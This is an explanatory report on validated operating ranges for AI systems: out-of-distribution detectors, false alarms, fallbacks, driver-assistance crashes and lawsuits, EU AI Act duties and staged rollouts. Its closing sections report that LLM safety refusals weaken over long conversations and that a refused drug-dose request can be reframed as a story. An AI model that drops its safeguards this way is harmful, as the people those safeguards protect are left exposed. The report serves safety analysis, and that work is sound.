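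The argument requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 99 cases are daytime pictures and the new one comes from a foggy night, its score will probably rank near the top. If 40% of night pictures score above 0.7, the sets contain the correct label for only 60% of them, although the product's stated rate is still 90%. Large or empty sets may warn the user, but a confidently wrong model produces a small set that looks reassuring. If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the 99 cases can restore the guarantee, provided someone can estimate the change.

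Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If 5% of cases are foggy both before and after release, the method can reach 90% coverage overall while covering 94% of clear cases and only 14% of foggy ones. Developers who care about fog need to calibrate separately on foggy cases.

### How well detectors do on benchmarks

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results for 18 detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The underlying models classify photographs into 1,000 categories, and the detectors have to pick out pictures that belong to none of them. Performance is measured by AUC, as it was for the sepsis models earlier. Here, AUC is the probability that a detector rates an unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a familiar one.

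On the three main networks, the best detector reached 95.7% for pictures very different from the familiar categories, but the best result for pictures that closely resemble those categories was only 80.1%. Shin and Kim's addition, which measures distance along the few features most typical of the predicted class, raised the best result for similar pictures to 81.6%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 84.2% with a model trained on images and text together, but on only one of the two sets of similar pictures, so the figures are not directly comparable.

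The rankings also change from one network to another. A detector called ASH achieved the 95.7% on one network but scored 51.6% and 44.6% on the other two, about the same as chance. A published result is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a different model, and anyone who installs one has to test it on the model it will monitor.

*CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on CT scans used to predict cancer survival, where the data shifted because of differences between hospitals and scanners. Several standard detectors failed, and some rated familiar scans as more unusual than unfamiliar ones.

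Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, partly on photographs of skin with ink marks or colour charts that were absent from training. Most detectors did better when the mark was similar in colour to the skin lesion. The AUC of the Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, probably because colour varies a lot in the training data, so the distance formula above gives less weight to differences in colour. The missed marks also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black ink.

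### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring formulas won't solve these problems. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which familiar label to choose, and a distance score measures whether the input produces unusual features. Either score can therefore mislead the user about where the input came from.

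In one of their experiments, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537. No formula applied to those features could do much better, because they lacked the information needed to separate dogs from cats.

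To estimate how much information is missing in large networks, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector never has both to train on. Even with features from a very large network trained on pictures from across the internet, the classifier's AUC was more than 5 points short of 100%. Confidence scores can also wrongly mark familiar pictures as unfamiliar, because photographs that show several objects lower a model's confidence. Across 14 models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

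The usual remedies have limits. Comparing several versions of a model works less well as the training data grow, because the versions increasingly agree, even though unfamiliar inputs are no rarer. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of odd pictures helped with most new categories but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by over 10%. Adding a "none of these" label works only if the odd examples in training resemble those that turn up later.

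Supporters of detectors can reply that nobody has to rely on one alone. Hodge and colleagues see detection as part of a "safety-cage architecture" with several redundant monitors, and note that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. On this view, a detector is worth having if it catches some errors that other safeguards miss, whatever it measures. Anthony and colleagues add that a hospital's records show which scanner took a picture but not whether someone drew on the skin, so only a check of the image can find the ink.

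The reply is sound only if the layers fail on different inputs. Neither a confidence score nor a distance score would flag the dogs, because both depend on the same features. The runway experiment supports layering for gross faults such as heavy noise, where a crude check of the image succeeded and the model monitor did not, but it gives much less support for subtle faults. A safety case can reasonably count a detector as having some chance of catching an error, but it shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that an input is inside the range.

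### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of inputs are out of range, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are out of range and the detector flags 95 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

Five out of six alarms are false, even though the detector is far better than those in the benchmarks. With a 40% detection rate, the highest that Li and colleagues' figures imply, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a 95% detection rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

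The *base-rate fallacy* is judging an alarm without considering how rare the target is. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the warning about this fallacy in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson and argues that researchers still have no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

False alarms take time. If a radiologist spends ten minutes on each of the 590 flagged scans, the work takes 98 hours, including more than 80 on scans that the model could have handled. False alarms also change how people respond to warnings. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019), a paper on monitoring safety-critical software, warns that users get used to false warnings and learn to ignore true ones. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who worked from alerts grew tired and missed important events, especially in smaller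 regions. The alert system treated tens of thousands of alarms alike, though some mattered far more than others.

One way to set the alert threshold is to start from how many alerts staff can check. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a security system that produced about 4,650 scores a minute for operators who could check one alert a minute, so the threshold flagged roughly the most unusual 0.02%. This keeps the workload manageable, but the team has to measure separately how many real problems fall below the threshold.

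The alarm rate can be informative even when single alarms are not. In the example, the detector normally flags 5.9% of inputs. If a new scanner puts 20% of inputs out of range, the detector flags 23%, and 83% of those alarms are correct. Someone who plots the daily rate would see the jump within a day or two. Hodge and colleagues describe control charts, borrowed from factory quality control, that distinguish such a change from ordinary variation.

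### Choosing a fallback

A *fallback* is what the system does when it can't rely on the model. The main options are to abstain, hand over to a person, slow down or stop. Abstaining suits a model whose answer can wait. For example, if the scan reader withholds its result, the patient waits some hours longer, provided that a radiologist then reads the scan.

A moving vehicle must be steered continuously. If a driver needs 8 seconds to take over safely, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) will cover 240 metres in that time and must still be steered.

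| Fallback | Time | Distance covered | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to half speed, braking gently | 7.5 seconds | 169 metres | Faster traffic closes in from behind |
| Hand over to the driver | 8 seconds | 240 metres | The driver acts before understanding the situation |
| Stop, braking gently | 15 seconds | 225 metres | The car stands in a traffic lane |
| Stop, braking hard | 5 seconds | 75 metres | The car behind runs into it |

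Gentle braking is 2 metres per second squared, and hard braking is 6. A driver who has stopped paying attention may need longer, which is one of the concerns about driver-assistance systems. If the camera sees only 100 metres ahead, hard braking is the only option in the table that fits within that distance.

The monitor's limit should therefore depend on how long the fallback takes. If a car's validated range ends at a motorway exit, a handover has to begin at least 240 metres before it. For conditions that worsen gradually, such as fog, the alarm should sound while the car is still inside its range. Sudden changes allow no such margin, so the car has to drive slowly enough beforehand to cope with them. Hodge and colleagues describe a switching program that calculates which states the system could reach within a short time and passes control to a simpler safety controller if any of them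 is unsafe.

A fallback also has a validated range. Suppose the rescue drone's monitor flags the light as too poor for the camera model, and the drone responds by landing. Landing safely requires checking that nobody is underneath, which the drone can't do with its camera in that light. Climbing and flying home on satellite positioning might be safer, if the battery lasts. Fallbacks can also fail together. One bank of fog may trigger a handover in every car on a road, and a new scanner may send a whole morning's scans to a single radiologist.

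### When acting on an alarm does more harm than good

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether interventions help, using simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They saved the state of each attempt at regular steps and restarted it many times from each saved point. They then compared letting the model continue with making the arm perform a scripted recovery movement, in which it pauses, lets go of any object and draws back.

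In one main test, 66 of 481 attempts failed. Only 14 of these failures were recoverable, meaning that they contained a saved point from which carrying on had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. The last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress, detected 88% of the failures, but on average at step 133. Adding the recovery movement as a second option raised the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 34. In another test, with a deliberately weakened model, 41 of 87 failures were recoverable with the movement, compared with 51 by carrying on.

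They also calculated how many false alarms are affordable if every alarm makes the robot stop and start again. Let one reset cost 1 unit, and let a typical successful attempt cost 0.1. Stopping a doomed attempt at once saves about 0.23 units, and needlessly stopping a good one costs about 1.24, for the reset and the new attempt. With 13.7% of attempts failing, the savings and costs are equal when

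0.137 × 0.23 = 0.863 × f × 1.24, which gives f ≈ 2.9%.

In the two main tests, even a monitor that detected failures perfectly would do more harm than good if it also stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good attempts, depending on the test. The progress monitor detects failures late and misses some, which lowers its false-alarm limit to 1.0%, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Alarms did much less harm when they triggered the recovery movement instead of a reset, but in the main tests no monitor was clearly better than leaving the robot alone.

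These failures only wasted time, because in each one the attempt ran out of steps. Where a failure can injure someone, stopping early is far more valuable, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable. The acceptable rate is still worth calculating for each use, based on the consequences in that use, because the common default of 5% is not necessarily right.

Developers also need a rule for when the model may resume control. If the drone's limit is 100 lux and the light hovers around that value at dusk, control could pass back and forth every few seconds, and each handover carries risk. A common solution is to use two limits. The model hands over control below 100 lux and takes it back only when the light has stayed above 150 lux for a minute.

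## How to control, extend and answer for uses beyond the intended purpose

Someone must decide in advance whether a system will refuse to work or only warn the user when a monitor detects that the model has left its validated range. Carmakers have tried both approaches with driver assistance. Accident investigators and a jury have examined some of the crashes that followed.

### Warnings and locks in driver assistance

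Tesla's Autopilot is a *Level 2* system, which means it steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. According to the owner's manual, it is designed for limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

In May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla hit a truck crossing the highway. The road had many intersections and driveways, according to Consumer Reports, and the car had given Brown seven visual warnings and six chimes telling him to put his hands on the wheel. After examining the crash, the NTSB, a US safety board that investigates transport accidents but can't make rules, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, the road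 safety regulator, to develop a way to verify that the carmakers had done so. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do this and would act if it found defects.

A second driver died in much the same way at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that 34 roads and driveways joined the highway within five miles. The driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, at 69 mph, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the car would give its first warning only after about 25 seconds without hands. A lock based on road type would have prevented automatic steering from turning on, and the NTSB noted that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road. It attributed the crash mainly to the truck driver's failure to yield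 and the car driver's inattention, and listed Tesla's failure to limit the system's use as a contributing factor.

Eight weeks later, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car drove through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot had capped the car's speed at 45 mph because it was not on a highway, and McGee overrode the cap with the accelerator. So the car had the information needed to prevent Autopilot from engaging, but the software used it only to limit speed.

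Ford's BlueCruise system allows hands-free driving only on roads that Ford has approved, though its hands-on version works on most roads with suitable lane markings. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises the geofence on hands-free driving because it doesn't rely on drivers to follow a rule. But in early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on approved roads and killed three people. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances, and each glance reset the timer for the inattention alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was going 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The work zone had narrower lanes but was still inside the geofence, and BlueCruise did not adapt to it.

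| Control | Where it was in place | Why it didn't prevent the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the manual | All three Tesla crashes | Drivers could ignore it or never read it |
| Alerts while driving | Williston and Delray Beach | One driver crashed after 13 alerts, the other before the first was due |
| Suspension for inattention | Key Largo | Shifting to park and back to drive ended it; McGee had 23 suspensions in three months |
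| Speed cap | Key Largo | The accelerator overrode it |
| Geofence | San Antonio and Philadelphia | The crashes happened on permitted roads |

These cases support using locks for conditions that a system can check before it starts. They don't show how many deaths a lock would prevent, because they are individual crashes, not a comparison of crash rates. A lock also helps only if what people do instead is safer. A driver who can't use Autopilot on a country road has to steer, but can still reach for a phone.

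Locks are harder to build for conditions that change during a journey, such as sun glare, because a map can't show where they will occur. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. In these crashes, the system failed to recognise glare and other common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. A lock triggered by poor visibility would depend on the same detection software, so it would have failed in the same crashes.

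### The driver's responsibility and the Florida verdict

Tesla told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. It added that Autopilot was safe even on undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. Tesla's position has some support. Guidance from SAE, the engineering society that defined the levels, left the driver to decide where to use a Level 2 system, and McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job.

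But the argument relies on drivers staying alert while they monitor automation, and the NTSB cites decades of research showing that people struggle to do this. It also cites a survey in which the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. If half the owners of a system misunderstand it, their misuse is foreseeable, and the manufacturer is in a better position to prevent it than any one driver is.

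Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Florida courts can judge a design by whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or by whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. In June 2025 the court let the case go to trial. It held that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it wasn't designed for, and because it did too little to make sure they were paying attention, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, adds in *Benavides v. Tesla* that the court thought stricter limits on where Autopilot worked could count as a feasible alternative.

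In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* suggests that the jury accepted both theories of defect, so nobody can tell whether the missing lock would have been enough for the verdict by itself. The verdict therefore shouldn't be read as a ruling that carmakers must install geofences. The parties also disputed whether a lock would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been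 distracted even without Autopilot. But one of them thought that the stricter suspension rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have barred McGee from using Autopilot that day.

Tesla has appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, argues that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, and that in 2019 geofencing was neither customary nor something ordinary buyers expected. The Chamber also argues that if adding one safety feature makes a company liable for leaving out others, companies will add fewer. The point about custom is fair, but it is hard to argue that a geofence was beyond the state of the art, because the NTSB had asked for this kind of restriction in 2017 and McGee's car could already tell a highway from another road. The Chamber also warns about cars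 that brake for phantom hazards, but that warning concerns automatic braking, another feature the plaintiffs wanted, and does not apply to geofences.

Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) case page. In a separate case about how Tesla described its cars' self-driving abilities, a federal appeals court undid a class action by customers, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports.

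Regulators have moved slowly. Tesla recalled Autopilot after NHTSA criticised its controls, but the recall did not restrict the system to suitable roads. After 20 further crashes, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the stage that usually precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The same month, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on Level 2 systems, having found that the lack of federal guidance had led to gaps in their design.

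### How the EU AI Act divides responsibility

In the Florida case, a jury divided responsibility six years after the crash. The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance, mainly to the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally.

Under Article 3, the *intended purpose* is the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Using Autopilot on a country road would fit the second definition well.

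According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must include its intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The provider must also describe circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if they arise only through foreseeable misuse. This partly fills a gap left by Article 10, under which the maker of a sepsis alarm for adults needn't record that its data include no children. If the maker can foresee that a hospital will try the alarm on a children's ward, it must include a warning about the danger in the instructions.

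Under Article 26, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must also assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. The requirement for technical measures is important because a hospital that only emails the manual to its staff has done less than one that also blocks the alarm for patients under 18.

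Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a hospital buys software that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed overnight, so that managers can plan. This use is not high-risk. On a typical day 200 patients arrive, the software flags 50, and the hospital admits 50, so the forecast is perfect for planning beds. But only 35 of the flagged patients were admitted. The software missed 15 patients who were admitted and wrongly flagged 15 who were not, and these errors cancel out in the total.

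The emergency department then starts to use the flags to decide whom doctors see first. Only the purpose has changed, as in the earlier X-ray example, but the 15 missed patients, 30% of those ill enough to need a bed, now go to the back of the queue. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, when the Act's duties for such uses apply, the hospital will need a risk management system, technical documentation, suitable data and a conformity assessment before it can use the software this way. The software may also count as a medical device and fall under separate rules. The original supplier must give the hospital information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system.

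| What the hospital does | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|
| Plans beds with the bed software | No high-risk duties |
| Sorts emergency patients with it | The hospital becomes the provider |
| Uses the adult sepsis alarm on children, with the software unchanged | The hospital breaches Article 26; whether it becomes the provider is unclear |
| Retrains the alarm on children's records without the supplier's involvement | The hospital probably becomes the provider through a substantial modification |

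The third row is unclear. The alarm is already high-risk, so the rule about changing the purpose of systems that aren't high-risk doesn't apply. A *substantial modification* can include a change of intended purpose, but the Act defines it as "a change to an AI system", and a hospital could argue that moving the alarm to another ward doesn't change the system.

Article 25 also works best when somebody deliberately decides to change a system's purpose. But a nurse may notice that flagged patients tend to be sicker and start calling them first, and within a few months everyone does it. The hospital would then be using the score for a new purpose that nobody had approved. Asking staff periodically what they use each score for would probably reveal this sooner than any check of the data.

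### Who may set the limits?

The AI Act lets the provider define the intended purpose, but it does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are in dispute over whether a supplier can set limits that its government customer doesn't want. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

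Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance rest on different arguments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That is a claim about the validated range, and Anthropic is in a good position to make it because it has tested the models. Anthropic objects to the purpose of surveillance itself, so its objection would hold even if tests showed that a model was very good at searching through people's messages.

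The Pentagon holds that the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. It also argues that a supplier able to influence its models after delivery is a security risk, since commanders need to know a system will work when they rely on it. This concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of the two limits, because a lock that the supplier controls gives it power over the user as well as protecting against misuse.

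In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

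These rulings are about how the government may treat a supplier that insists on limits, not whether a model is fit for a use that its supplier has ruled out. Even if a buyer has the authority to override a limit, the test results for that use are still missing. Whoever changes the purpose should be responsible for showing that the model is safe for it, which is the principle behind Article 25.

### How to extend a range

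Extending a model to new conditions or purposes is often worthwhile, and without a proper procedure, people usually do it informally. Suppose the hospital from the earlier risk register now wants to use its scan reader, tested only on adults, to read children's scans.

The hospital begins by analysing the new use, as US regulators suggest banks do when they extend a model beyond its original purpose. It lists what will differ, such as organ size, how the disease looks, how often it occurs and what happens to a child whose scan the model wrongly clears. It also decides what performance would be good enough before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year on a project can easily persuade itself that a miss rate of 15% is acceptable.

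The analysis should also establish whether the change needs a regulator's permission. In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance authorisation for some changes to a medical device through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again for each one.

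A plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also advises manufacturers to generally stay within the *indications for use*, which describe the disease and the patients the device is for. So the maker of the scan reader could plan to retrain it for another brand of scanner, but extending it from adults to children would normally need a new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications, and Article 13 requires the provider to list them in the instructions.

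Next, the hospital runs the model silently. The model processes every child's scan as it arrives, but nobody treating the child sees the result, and a radiologist reads the scan as usual. A silent run carries little risk and, unlike a test on old records, shows whether the model can handle missing data and late images. It doesn't show how staff will behave once they can see the output. The hospital also has to follow up children whom both the model and the radiologist cleared, or it will never learn about the cases that both missed.

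If the silent run goes well, the hospital releases the model in stages, each with less human checking than the one before. For example, a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The details come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), and the last column is calculated with the rule of three.

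| Patients | What the physician does | Upper bound on the error rate if there have been no errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | 3% after 100 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% after 500 |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

From patient 101 onwards, a wrong prescription can reach someone before a physician sees it. This is easier to accept because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake in a way that later review cannot. For a drug that could kill a patient, 100 approved cases would be far too few to justify the next stage.

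A patient count doesn't show who the patients were. If a treatment is unsafe for 1% of patients, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 will include none of them. It would be better to require both a total and a minimum number of cases for each condition that matters, as in a written range.

A similar calculation applies to the weekly samples. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and gets 1% of prescriptions wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The chance of finding an error in any one week is 18%, so finding the first one takes five or six weeks on average, by which time about 55 patients have received a wrong prescription. A physician who checked 100 a week would usually find one within two weeks.

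### Stopping rules

For each stage, the hospital needs to set a *stopping rule* in advance, a result that ends the extension. Suppose the hospital will accept a miss rate of 10% in children, the same as its radiologist's. During the silent run, it could end the extension as soon as the model has missed seven of the first 30 children with the disease.

| True miss rate in children | Chance that the rule stops the extension |
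|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 30% | 84% |

The rule lets through most models that miss twice as many cases as they should, as did the earlier test of the sepsis alarm on 20 children. The hospital has only about 30 cases a year, so a stricter test would take several years, or one year if it pooled its cases with other hospitals.

Counting misses lets the hospital check after every case without raising the chance of a false stop above 3%. A rule based on a running percentage works badly at the start. If the hospital stopped whenever the miss rate so far exceeded 20%, it would have a 10% chance of stopping an acceptable model at the first child with the disease.

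Some events should stop the extension regardless of the count, such as a death to which the model's output contributed or a logging failure that makes errors impossible to trace. One named person should be able to stop it without waiting for a committee. McGee's suspensions show the risk of letting the user cancel the stop, so only someone who doesn't benefit from continued use should be able to restart it.

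The hospital must also remain able to work without the model. If it has let its paediatric radiologist go because the first two stages went well, nobody will be available to read the scans when the rule requires stopping, and the person in charge will be under great pressure to ignore it. The hospital should therefore keep its old way of working in place until the last stage has run for some time, and include the cost of doing so in the cost of the extension.

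## How to set a range for general-purpose models

A scan reader accepts only scans, so a hospital can't start using it for something else without deciding to. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accepts almost anything a person can type or upload. The same model will draft a letter, check a contract or suggest a drug dose, and nothing marks when a user moves from one task to another. Its developer can't list all these uses because users keep finding new ones.

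A general-purpose model's training data don't define its range either. Christensen and colleagues could measure how far a new flight condition was from the recorded ones, but an LLM learns from so much text that nearly every request resembles something in it. That resemblance is poor evidence that the answer will be right. Official guidance may also not cover these models; the US banking guidance, for example, excludes generative AI.

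### Three proposals

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending the operational design domain from cars to AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This follows the practice in aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle.

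Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application; the people involved, from users to those who label the data; the *vector*, meaning the part of the system where a problem arises or spreads; protected characteristics such as race; and assets such as data and money. Assessors choose an application, then go through combinations of the other categories and write down what could go wrong. For a skin cancer classifier, combining "training data" with "race" helps them identify the risk that it will miss cancers in patients whose skin colour is underrepresented in the data.

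This proposal is valuable because it replaces the question of whether an LLM is safe, which nobody can answer, with one that a hospital or a law firm can investigate. But a public chatbot has no single intended use, and assessing thousands of uses separately may cost too much. Khlaaf also concedes that estimating how likely an AI system is to fail is an open problem. The categories are more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. They include language only as a protected characteristic and omit conversation length, though Khlaaf encourages users to add categories.

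Another option is to rely on the developer's broad testing. A developer can run tests that no hospital could afford, and every customer benefits from the results. Broad ability is also some evidence of how a model will perform on untested tasks, since a model that does well in law, medicine and physics will probably handle an unfamiliar kind of letter. The main objection is that these tests keep constant some of the conditions that vary most in use, since a typical test gives the model a complete question in one message and scores one answer.

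The most cautious proposal is to keep LLMs out of high-stakes uses until someone has validated them there. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new use and keeps patients from becoming test subjects without knowing it. But the restriction also withholds any benefit the model would have brought, and people may turn to something worse. It is hard to enforce on a model that accepts any input, because if the model refuses to give a drug dose, the user can ask for it as part of a story. Customers may also reject a supplier's limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

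### When instructions arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) provides the best evidence on what ordinary tests leave out. Laban and Hayashi split 600 instructions from standard tests into short parts, for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long he will take to get ready, and each later message adds a fact. Another model played the user. With 15 models and ten runs of each task, this produced more than 200,000 conversations.

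When an instruction was split across several messages, the models scored 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. The rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their performance when all the parts came as a list in a single message. The models also lost little ability, since their scores in good runs fell by only 16%. But the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to guess missing facts, offer a complete answer too early and then build on it. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

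Repeating the information recovers only part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction and 59 with the split one. When the user restated everything at the end, it scored 77.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models and found that summarising was the most stable task. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and the small model Qwen3-14B lost 22. Grok had the highest score on full instructions but not the smallest loss, so a buyer can't tell from single-message scores which model will lose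 the least in conversation.

Li and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had them answer the last message again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed on any rerun, but in a check on one model, the replacement had an effect beyond this variation. The model's own replies are part of its input, so a written range that limits only what the user enters is incomplete.

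Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misreading what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so the weakness isn't inherent in LLMs. Giving a model documents to consult is less effective. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that every method of looking up documents improved answers, but that performance still dropped in conversation with each method.

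Medical conversations show a similar pattern. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on first questions and 59 on follow-ups, while the weaker GPT-4o fell from 58 to 50. This comparison is less controlled than Laban and Hayashi's, because the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Conversation length can also affect a model's safeguards. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

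If an organisation's risk register lists "the model refuses" as a control, that control also has a validated range. Testing each forbidden request in a new conversation gives little evidence of whether the model will still refuse at the hundredth message.

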